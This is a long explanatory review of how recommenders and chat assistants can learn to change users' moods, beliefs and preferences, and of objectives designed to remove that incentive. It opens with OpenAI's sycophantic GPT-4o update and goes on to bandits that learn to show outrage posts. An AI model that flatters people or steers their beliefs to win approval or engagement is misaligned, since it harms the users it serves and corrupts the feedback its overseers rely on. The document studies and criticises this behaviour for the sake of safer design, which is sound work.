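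"Probably" is appropriate because OpenAI had changed several things at once. It had also tried to make better use of fresh data and the assistant's memory of each user, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data, which would show how much that signal contributed.

The tests before release also failed to stop the update. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences between replies and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. User approval had therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, and the company later rejected the model's behaviour.

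OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people eventually tire of flattery, as they might of clickbait, but it could make matters worse if flattery builds trust that keeps them coming back. The participants who talked to the flattering chatbot for eight rounds trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, but Cheng and colleagues didn't track whether they did.

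OpenAI's accounts describe the assistant's behaviour but include no measurement of whether users became angrier or surer of themselves. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have taught the model to please people as they already were, which would produce much the same replies as learning to change them.

### Whether a deployed system exploits the change

No experiment or company account discussed here shows that a deployed system chose content because of the change it would cause in the user. X's algorithm changed some people's opinions, but it may have selected conservative posts because they drew engagement directly, or because of the company's choices. In the eight-round conversations with flattering chatbots, the researchers told the model whose side to take, and in the experiment with written replies, they selected the replies in advance.

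To show exploitation, we would have to know what the system would have chosen if changing people had brought it no reward. We can't learn this by observing its users, because accidental and rewarded changes can come from the same posts. To find out, we have to train the system in more than one way.

A company with a chat assistant could randomly split its users into two halves. One half would rate each reply immediately. The other half would rate it after reading something independent that returned their judgement to roughly where it had been before the conversation. The company would train one assistant on each set of ratings, repeat the training several times to allow for chance, and give all the assistants the same new disputes. If those trained on immediate ratings flattered people more, the likely reason would be that training had rewarded them for changing people's judgement. The company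 would also have to check that the reading hadn't simply made people stricter about every kind of reply.

Testing a news feed would take longer, because the change in users may build up over weeks. The company could use a two-stage trial to estimate how much extra engagement each kind of post brings later by changing people. It could then train two recommenders on the same logs, subtract that extra engagement from the reward of only one, and compare what they show to the same users. If the recommender with the unadjusted reward exploits the change, it would show more of the posts that cause it than the other recommender does.

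Both tests need surveys that measure people's moods or opinions separately from their clicks, since you can't tell from a click why someone made it. They also need records of the posts or replies the system could have chosen, the score it gave each one and the exact reward used in training. Outside researchers have done part of this without a platform's help by paying people to switch feeds, reordering posts in participants' browsers and surveying them afterwards. But they can't retrain X's recommender or ChatGPT with a different reward, so the decisive comparison depends on the companies that run them.

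## When influence counts as manipulation

If a company ran these comparisons and found that its recommender chooses posts for the change they cause in people, that wouldn't by itself show that the recommender had manipulated anyone. A good teacher also chooses exercises for the change they cause in students. We need a further criterion to decide which influence is objectionable.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't propose a single definition. They describe four considerations that existing definitions draw on:

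- Incentive: changing people in this way raises the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

We can test these on three invented cases. A film service shows a thriller trailer that excites viewers, who then click to watch the film. A news feed shows posts that make people angry, because angry people click more. A music service slips an unfamiliar jazz track into each playlist until the listener comes to like jazz. The listener then uses the service more, because there is more to enjoy.

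### How the criteria divide the cases

All three cases meet the incentive criterion, because the content changes the user in a way that brings engagement. An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that an untrained system with random settings could behave manipulatively, though this is extremely unlikely, and that a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour from the text it learns to imitate. They still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

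Of the three cases, the jazz recommendations are the most benign, but they could also be the most intentional. The trailer and the angry post each get a click immediately, so a bandit can learn to show them just by comparing click rates. The jazz tracks reduce listening at first and increase it weeks later. To learn to keep recommending them, a system would have to credit early tracks with later listening, which looks much more like planning.

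Some researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulation, even when it does no harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a system for ordering maths exercises would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe. People can also consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more maths.

Unlike the other examples, the trailer influences people openly, because everyone knows that trailers try to excite them. Readers of an infuriating post may not know that the feed put it first because it infuriates people, and the listener may not notice the jazz. Many definitions of manipulation rely on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about language models, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy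 for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. That happens here if we think the music service is harmless, because the criterion groups it with the feed that angers people.

Whether a feed counts as covert also depends on how much users must know about it. Nearly every feed is covert if they must understand how the company trained its ranking model, but hardly any are if they only need to know that software picks the posts.

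Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But a person may know that a feed enrages them, wish it didn't, and keep scrolling. That person hasn't assented to the influence. They also haven't been coerced, because the paper elsewhere defines coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and they can close the app.

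Kenton and colleagues include bypassing a person's rational deliberation in their definition of manipulation, but acknowledge that this might wrongly count a story that plays on emotions as manipulation. It might wrongly count the trailer for the same reason. Harm is the only criterion that separates the angry feed from both other cases, but applying it requires a value judgement. Anger isn't always bad for people, since a report that the local water is poisoned ought to anger those who drink it. And someone who thinks that bypassing a person's judgement is itself a harm could object to the jazz, however much the listener enjoys it.

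### Whether an incentive without intent is enough

A system doesn't manipulate anyone if it never acts on its incentive to do so. A single rewarded act may not be enough either. A system taking random actions during training might do something covert and harmful that its objective happens to reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think calling this manipulation would be too lax, because the system doesn't behave that way consistently.

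The simple bandit that learned to show the outrage post is a harder case because it systematically angers people without representing their mood. Whether it has intent depends on the account we use. Kenton and colleagues describe agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The bandit fits this description because, if posts had no effect on mood, it would learn to show the calm post, which calm users click more often. Ashton's basic definition of intent requires more, including that the system can observe the result and foresees that its action will cause it. The bandit neither observes nor foresees anger, so by this definition it doesn't intend to anger anyone.

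The stricter definition would exclude the systems that can most easily learn to anger people. Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about the means. A company that knows the effect of its outrage posts and leaves the reward unchanged fits this description better than its bandit algorithm does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also hold designers responsible for safety, however we describe a system's intent.

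If a system has learned to respond to the incentive, keeps doing so, and affects people badly, an engineer has reason enough to change the reward. Intent matters more in law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a prohibition on using manipulative techniques "purposefully", and proposes to look for a systematic pattern of behaviour rather than human-like reasoning, a test the bandit could meet.

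### When the user's verdict changes

A person may judge the same policy in opposite ways before and after it changes them, so leaving the value judgement to the user might not settle whether the policy is harmful. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Each reward function evaluates the whole policy, including the steps at which the person would be in a different state.

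Bob's case is ambiguous in this way. Over ten steps, his original reward function gives a total of 100 for never showing him the theories and −1,000 for always showing them. The reward function he has as a believer gives −1,000 for never showing them and 1,000 for always showing them. Most of us would side with the original Bob.

The personal-trainer case has the same numbers, and the actions have the same effects. If the AI trainer leaves Diana on the couch, she stays tired and doesn't want it to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her, she becomes energised and wants it to keep nudging her, even at times when she would be tired and wouldn't want it. Many people would say the trainer should nudge her, because the energised Diana better represents what she really wants. But Carroll and colleagues label the nudging policy hard to assess, since Diana may be entitled to be left alone.

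Suppose we should trust the original Bob and the energised Diana. If a system might serve either of them, a formula that uses only their scores and the effects of the system's actions will give the same answer in both cases, so the system will either wrongly convert Bob or wrongly leave Diana inactive.

Two tests from the philosophy of nudging have this limitation. Paul and Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgment. This test allows both Diana's workout and Bob's conversion. Pettigrew notes that a nudge may have produced the very preferences that approve of it, and suggests that the person should judge it beneficial both before and after. This protects Bob but also rules out nudging Diana.

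Pettigrew refines his test in a way that might distinguish Bob from Diana. He applies it to "global" utilities, which give some weight to what the person values at other times. Tired Diana might admit that she will be glad of the nudge later, whereas Bob might give no weight to his future self as a conspiracy theorist. But the weights require additional information about Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that we can cleanly separate these weights from a person's current preferences, which may already include a view about whom they want to become.

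### Whether a fuller description would settle it

One objection is that the two cases look identical only because the model leaves out too much. The mathematics would differ if the model included the fact that Bob's new beliefs are false, or that Diana had signed up for the trainer herself.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but reply that no practical method could complete it. Methods that infer what people want from their behaviour also treat their mistakes as preferences, so a weak chess player may appear to be trying to lose. Researchers would need either a correct model of every human bias or feedback from people in an ideal state of mind. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought such an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Even perfectly accurate scores might coincide, because Bob's 100 and Diana's 100 may not be on a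 common scale.

A more technical version of the objection is that the system's state could include the user's cognitive state, so that one reward function covers everything. Carroll and colleagues answer that if the user evaluates each moment from their current state, the objective is the real-time reward, which can favour converting Bob. Otherwise, the designer still has to decide which of the user's states to evaluate from.

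They also prove that once someone has chosen an objective, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function. The proof puts the full history into the state and gives the whole value of that history as reward at the end. This works for both an objective that converts Bob and one that protects him, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

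The reply is convincing for a recommender that learns from clicks, but weaker as an account of how people judge such cases. A regulator could ask whether the system told Bob the truth or let Diana switch the nudges off, and the answers might be enough to decide whether it manipulated them, without a perfect model of either person. But those questions are about how the change happened, which the scores don't record.

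### Choosing the world without the system

Measuring a recommender's influence on a user means comparing how the user developed with how they would have developed without the system. The easiest substitute for that second case is the user's initial state, but this treats any significant change as suspect, even though people change without the system too and a news recommender has to change someone's beliefs to keep them informed.

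An estimate of how the person would have changed without the system depends on what "without the system" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as possible baselines. The invented figures below are for a person whose hostility towards a political party is 6 out of 10 after a year on a feed.

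| What the person would have had instead | Hostility after a year | Influence of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| No social media | 4 | +2 |
| Random posts | 5 | +1 |
| Newest posts first | 6 | 0 |
| A competitor's feed | 7 | −1 |

The same feed has made this person more hostile, less hostile or no different, depending on which row is used. A company comparing itself with its competitors and a parent deciding whether to allow a phone could reasonably use different rows.

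We also have to choose when the system disappears. A 25-year-old who has used feeds since the age of 12 may have found some of their friends, interests and news sources through them, and would keep most of these if the feeds vanished today. In the seven-week experiment on X, switching the algorithm off didn't move people's opinions back, apparently because they still followed the accounts it had led them to. A comparison that begins today could therefore find little influence even if one that began before the person joined would find a great deal. For the earlier comparison, we would need to know how the same person would have grown up without feeds, among friends who either used them or didn't, and we can't learn that from experiments on today's users.

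Even a perfect estimate of how a person would have changed without the recommender wouldn't be a moral standard. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider a person who would have become more polarised without it. By this comparison, a feed would count as influencing that person if it kept them moderate, but not if it let them become more polarised. Carroll and colleagues keep the comparison with inaction as a theoretical tool, and recommend more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. Designers can't always avoid choosing a baseline, because some objectives meant to remove the incentive to change users build one into the reward.

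Another approach is to ask people directly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, have its recommenders take the answers into account, and later ask whether users approve of any change. Asking users in advance doesn't require imagining a world without feeds, but asking for their approval afterwards has the same weakness as asking Bob after his conversion.

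### Users in conflict with themselves

People's behaviour on a service can also differ from what they want from it, even when their preferences stay the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

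Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the person carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

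For a user who visits the platform,

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted. The second covers items they consume after system 2 has had enough, each of which takes up time worth W and gives nothing back. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net benefit |
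|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

If p rises above about 0.91, the net benefit of a visit becomes negative. The user, whose System 2 decides whether to visit, foresees this and stops visiting altogether. If a company kept making its content more moreish, sessions would grow to about 15 items and then drop to zero.

The user is the same in every row and only the content differs, so surveying the user's preferences before and after would show no shift, even though nine-tenths of the benefit is lost. There may still be an instrumental control incentive on the momentary impulse to continue, but that impulse has no lasting effect on the user.

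Session length doesn't reveal the problem, because content with p = 0 and q = 8/9 also produces sessions of nine items, but with a net benefit of 18 instead of 6. Engagement and net benefit can also diverge without moreishness. Suppose someone wants to pair their headphones with their phone. One clear video with v = 6 and q = 0 brings a net benefit of 5. A series of poor ones with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 keeps the person for five videos and brings 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or has a higher q and a lower v. They also show that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit possible.

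To find out which situation it is in, a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend and compare this with the time they do spend, as a later version of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) suggests. In the row with nine items, people wanted five. This gap is a useful warning, but minimising it would be a poor target because someone who never visits has no gap.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) shows that merely offering one more item can do harm. Suppose a person choosing what to watch weights lasting benefit at 0.4 and temptation at 0.6. A documentary with a benefit of 10 and a temptation of 2 scores 5.2. If the service adds a gossip clip with a benefit of 1 and a temptation of 9, the clip scores 5.8, so the person watches it instead and gets a tenth of the benefit.

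Whether these count as losses depends on whose judgement we use. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, the kind of choice we couldn't make for Bob and Diana from the scores alone. Someone could reply that strict planners undervalue an idle evening. But if we accept the choice, the model also makes it harder to argue that manipulation must be covert. System 2 knows how moreish the content is and allows for it before every visit, so nothing is hidden from the user, who still loses most of the benefit.

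## Objectives designed to remove the incentive

Once designers have decided which changes in people a recommender shouldn't be rewarded for, they can try to rewrite its training objective to remove that reward. The main proposals score a recommendation by a hypothetical response instead of the changed user's own. This might be how the user would have responded before the change, or how they would respond now if they had never used the recommender.

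### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts still affect opinions, but the user's influenced opinions no longer affect the score:

posts → influenced opinions

posts → predicted clicks

A system rewarded for predicted clicks gains nothing from changing the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to choose posts that suit the user. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, excluding the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest doing this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one the user was offered.

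This helps with the page of two posts, where each post affects mood only after the user decides whether to click on it. A calm user clicks on an outrage post with probability 0.25 and on a calm post with probability 0.30, so the model predicts 0.50 clicks for two outrage posts and 0.60 for two calm ones. The recommender therefore shows the calm posts. The company gives up some engagement, because two outrage posts would actually have received 0.75 clicks.

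Offering posts one at a time doesn't remove the incentive if a post changes the user before they respond to it. In the original two-post example, a model trained on single posts correctly predicts 0.50 for the outrage post, so the recommender still shows it. The designers need the figure for users who stay calm, 0.25, which the click log doesn't contain.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more general form of this problem. Everitt, who also worked on the proposal, is a co-author. Theectional method adds a second node to the diagram for each variable, representing the rule that determines the variable from its causes. For influenced opinions, this is the rule for how people react to posts. The researchers then ask whether training would produce a different policy if that rule were different.

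If a company fits its click model to past user data, as is common, the answer is yes. People who reacted differently to posts would leave different data, which would change the model's predictions and the policy trained on them:

how people react to posts → click model → policy

Such a system's influence on users is goal-directed under the test in *Discovering Agents*, as is the simple bandit's, although the original diagram shows no path from users' influenced opinions to the score.

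Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of click model in mind. But the same diagram fits both kinds, so it can't show which one a company has built. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test for incentives is reliable only if the rule for each non-decision variable doesn't depend on the rules for other variables. A click model learned from users breaks this condition.

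The user's behaviour can also bring the incentive back, even if the model describes the original user perfectly. Suppose the system adds up predicted clicks over a session, and a calm user views ten posts while an agitated user views fourteen. If the model predicts 0.30 clicks for each calm post and 0.25 for each outrage post, a calm session scores 3.0 and an outrage session 3.5. The system gains from agitating people because agitated people stay longer and view more posts.

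Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a different objection, that a fixed model ignores genuine changes of interest. Suppose someone who clicks on 30% of football posts and 10% of gardening posts buys a house, and the two figures swap. A recommender rewarded by the old model keeps showing football, and the person's click rate on its recommendations falls from 30% to 10%. The company could refit the model, but the new clicks would also reflect any changes the recommender had caused. If the recommender were optimised over a period extending beyond the next refit, it could earn more reward by changing people now so that the new model would predict more clicks later.

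### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* offers a more general method. The designers first name the delicate state, such as the user's mood or preferences, and then train the system on the effects of its decisions that don't pass through it. Up to a constant that doesn't affect which decision is best, the score of a decision a is

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

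Here U is the total reward and Z is the delicate state. Z(ā) is the value Z would have had if the system had made a default decision, ā. The calculation assumes that later decisions follow the system's expected policy.

This objective uses the same kind of nested counterfactual as the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Z(ā) doesn't depend on a, so the decision can't affect the score through Z, and the system has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The method also deals with the session-length problem, because it works out how many posts the user would view in the default mood.

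If the calm post is the default in the two-post example, the outrage post scores 0.25 and the calm post 0.30. The system shows the calm post and gets an actual click rate of 0.30 instead of 0.50.

The result depends heavily on the default. If the default is the outrage post, the calculation assumes an agitated user, so the calm post scores 0.20 and the outrage post 0.50. The system then shows the outrage post and agitates people, although it has no incentive to do so. If the default policy shows the outrage post to a share p of users, the scores are

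calm post: 0.30 − 0.10p

outrage post: 0.25 + 0.25p

The system shows the outrage post if p is above one in seven, so it would do so even with a default that chooses between the two posts at random.

The paper suggests three ways to estimate the delicate state under the default:

- A policy baseline simulates how the state would develop under a policy the designers trust.
- A state baseline uses an assumed rule for how the state normally develops.
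- A fixed state keeps the value it has now. The paper treats the predicted-click proposal as an example of this.

Whichever method the designers use, the estimate must not depend on the system's current decision, or the incentive returns.

The first experiment uses a very small artificial world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. Taking the long path earns 1 and taking the short path earns 10. The agent can clear the short path by barging the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself. An ordinary agent does this and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long path and earns 1.

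The researchers then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward overall was 1.43. They also calculated what the agents would have earned with a penalty of 11 for barging, which was not part of either agent's training. The ordinary agent would have earned −1. The path-specific agent would have earned 1 without random actions and 0.9 with them.

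Similarly, a recommender trained this way wouldn't make people angry to get clicks, but it would still show outrage posts to people who were already angry if they clicked on those posts more.

The second experiment uses the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues built, again with population-based training. With users' preferences as the delicate state, the researchers changed only the score used to select recommenders, calculating it as if users had one of three sets of reference preferences:

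- their preferences at the start
- the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations
- preferences in which each type's favourite topic grew slightly more popular at every step

Over 100 runs, all three versions changed users' preferences less than ordinary selection did. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and the extra calculations added less than 15% to training time. Moving learners between groups of users, the remedy Krueger and colleagues tried, slowed the change in preferences at first but led to more of it in the end.

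Preferences still changed under all three versions. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which changes their preferences faster whether or not training rewards the change. The paper therefore concludes that removing the incentive doesn't ensure safety when the user state is unstable, in the sense that side effects can easily do harm. For example, the posts that someone finds most interesting, given their current world view, might also radicalise them. A path-specific recommender could still choose those posts because they interest the user.

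The method also reduced performance by different amounts in the two experiments. The agent by the river lost nine-tenths of its reward, because it could earn more only by moving the person, while the news recommenders lost almost no accuracy. For a real platform, the loss would depend on how much of its engagement comes from changing people, which the experiments on users have not established.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

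Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that a company should predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it, and should penalise shifts that differ too much from an acceptable reference. The method is meant to detect accidental changes as well as those the objective rewards.

The prediction starts from logs of the items each user saw and the one they chose. Preferences don't appear in the logs, so the researchers assume a rule that connects them to choices, in which a user's chance of choosing an item rises exponentially with its value to them. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the probability of each set of preferences the user might have next. The rule then converts these estimates into a predicted choice:

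P(choice) = sum over preferences u of P(choice | u, items shown) × P(u | history)

Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made. The researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet:

1. The network estimates the user's current preferences from their history.
2. The new recommender selects a list of items.
3. The simulation draws a choice from the predicted probabilities.
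4. It adds the list and the choice to the history, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 ten-step histories from simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The network predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of preference change, and it still did well when given a somewhat incorrect rule for how users choose. It also predicted well how preferences would change under random recommendations, although it had no data from a purely random recommender.

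The study uses two reference shifts. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would change with random recommendations, which the researchers call the natural preference shift. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Random recommendations are a practical approximation. For each reference, they measure

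distance = sum over steps of (value of the chosen item to the changed user − its value under the reference preferences)

The distance is large if the recommender gets people to choose things they wouldn't otherwise have valued. The penalised objective adds up the chosen item's value to the user as they are now, its value under their initial preferences and its value under the natural shift. The researchers gave all three equal weight.

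In the simulation, a user's preferences are a point on a circle. Users in two regions of the circle choose less randomly, which allows more engagement. This models Russell's concern about predictability. Users also tend to adopt preferences that they expect to be more rewarding. The table gives the average total value over an interaction for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
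|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the changed user (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under the natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle. The items they chose there had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalised long-horizon recommender kept preferences much closer to both references.

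Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is less than the unpenalised myopic recommender achieved. The penalised myopic recommender did better than the unpenalised one on all three measures, so a penalty doesn't always reduce engagement. However, they call the behaviour of myopic systems trained on the penalised objective somewhat arbitrary, so this result may not hold in other settings.

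A company would not want to test potentially harmful recommenders on its users, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the network's simulated choices and then tested them on the original simulated users. The penalty reduced long-horizon engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. It raised the sum of the three values from 3.36 to 15.52, which suggests that a good enough user model could replace training on live users.

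The network was less reliable at estimating the size of the harm. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table, it estimated a value of 2.05 under the natural shift, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked both penalised long-horizon recommenders above both unpenalised ones. A company using this method could therefore choose a better recommender but underestimate how much an unpenalised one would change people.

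The penalised objective also weakens the incentive without removing it, because the changed user's engagement still counts. Suppose the user in the two-post example would be calm under both references. With equal weights, the scores are

calm post: 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.90

outrage post: 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.00

The system still shows the outrage post. It would show the calm post only if the two references had a combined weight of more than 4, compared with 1 for actual engagement. The path-specific objective avoids this problem by leaving out the changed user's engagement, but it doesn't penalise side effects.

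The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that doing the same with real people would probably require much more data. They also accept that any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones. A listener who came to love jazz through a music service would have moved away from both references, so the objective could penalise the service for good recommendations.

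### Choosing whose evaluation counts

These proposals all have to choose which version of the user should evaluate the recommendations. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. Scoring each moment as the user would at the time, or every moment as they would at the end, can reward a system for turning them into a conspiracy theorist. Four of the other objectives try to prevent this by relying on the user's initial judgement, on the judgement they would have developed naturally, or on a comparison with what would happen if the system did nothing.

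The initial-reward objective judges every step by the user's initial preferences. If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system never shows him any. But if he already believes them, it keeps showing them. If he then happened to stop believing them, the system would convert him again, although he would now object. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot might keep encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them when the company trained its model of his preferences. Asking people about their preferences again from time to time may not help, since Bob would ask for more theories as long as he believed them.

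Optimising for a user's initial preferences can also lead a system to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek strongly wants to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to do so, but living as a poet would change his preferences and make him dislike it. An assistant that maximises reward according to his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now values each time step as a poet at −10.

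The natural-shifts objective evaluates each step from the state the person would have been in if the system had done nothing. This prevents Bob's lock-in. If he starts as a believer, the system shows him one theory because he believes in such theories at that moment. It then stops, because he would have stopped believing by the next step if left alone. The objective doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the system.

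The natural-shifts objective can also make clickbait worse. In the earlier example, if showing news counts as inaction, the objective always uses the trusting user's click probabilities, 0.40 for clickbait and 0.30 for news. Over ten recommendations, it scores clickbait at 4.0 and news at 3.0, so the system shows clickbait every time. But the real user is disillusioned after the first recommendation and clicks on each later one with probability 0.05, which brings the expected total to only 0.85 clicks.

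Ordinary long-horizon training gives a recommender an incentive to protect the user's trust, because trust brings later clicks. The natural-shifts objective removes this incentive along with the incentive to manipulate people. A path-specific objective would do the same if the designers treated trust as delicate. Designers may therefore want to leave some parts of the user state out of the restriction, as the news-feed experiment did with loyalty.

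Constrained real-time reward adds up the user's evaluations at each moment but allows only policies under which the user develops exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out all influence as Carroll and colleagues define it, including good influence. In most of their examples, the best remaining policy is to do nothing.

They also propose an objective called ParetoUD, which allows influence only if every version of the user accepts it. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

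expected total for the policy ≥ expected total for doing nothing

according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one of the reward functions without being worse by another.

Over ten steps, Bob's original reward function gives 100 − 110k to a policy that shows him k theories, compared with 100 for doing nothing. Showing him even one theory therefore fails the test, which protects Bob. The same numbers apply to Diana, so the test also prevents the AI trainer from ever nudging her to exercise.

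The table applies the four objectives to Bob and to the reader of clickbait. It leaves out the last step of a fixed horizon, when a change in the user can no longer affect the total.

| Objective | Bob, starting in his original state | Bob, starting as a believer | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | No theories | Theories at every step | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | No theories | One theory, then none | Clickbait |
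| Constrained real-time reward | No theories | No theories | News |
| ParetoUD | No theories | No theories | News |

All four objectives would leave a tired Diana on the couch.

ParetoUD gives every possible version of the user a veto, however small their objection. Suppose a listener values their usual playlist at 10 and one with jazz at 8, but would value the jazz playlist at 20 after coming to like jazz. The service couldn't play the jazz playlist, because the original listener would lose 2 points. The veto can also protect a bad status quo. If doing nothing meant leaving a feed of conspiracy theories as it was, the version of the user who believed them could veto any attempt to remove them.

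Carroll and colleagues recognise that ParetoUD may leave inaction as the only option, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for an AI companion or a persuasive chatbot, but less useful for a news site, which has to put something on its front page. A designer could instead choose one version of the user as the right judge, which Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, but would then have to defend the choice. This can still lead to unwanted influence, for example if the designer chooses the version of Derek who wants to be a poet.

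### What a platform could do with real users

The tests of path-specific objectives and preference-shift penalties used only simulated environments, and Carroll and colleagues used small constructed examples for their comparison. In these models the users' states are known, but a platform would have to estimate them.

Surveys are one practical substitute, because a company can add people's answers to the ranking score without modelling their preferences in detail. Ranking posts by stated preferences made hostile posts less common in a study by Milli and colleagues. But a survey doesn't remove the path from recommendations through the user to the reward, since a post can also change people's answers.

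The timing of the survey also matters. If a company asks people what they want before they use the feed and trains on those answers for a year, its objective is close to initial reward and risks lock-in. If it asks at the end of the year whether they are glad of what they saw, its objective is close to final reward, so the system could gain by changing their standards. Asking at both times would show whether the two judgements conflict, but the company would still have to decide which to follow.

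A company could also estimate a policy baseline from real people. It could assign a small random group to a default feed for several months, then train its click model on how that group responds to individual posts. The model would describe people whose interests the main recommender hadn't recently shaped, but would still capture changes with other causes, such as a new sport becoming popular. If the group was 1% of users and engaged 30% less than everyone else, total engagement would fall by only 0.3% while the company collected the data.

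The group would show only how people develop on average under the default feed, not how a particular person would have developed. It also wouldn't provide the missing figure in the two-post example, because an outrage post would agitate people in the group before they clicked, just as it does everyone else. The method is therefore better suited to slow preference shifts than to changes of mood within a single interaction.
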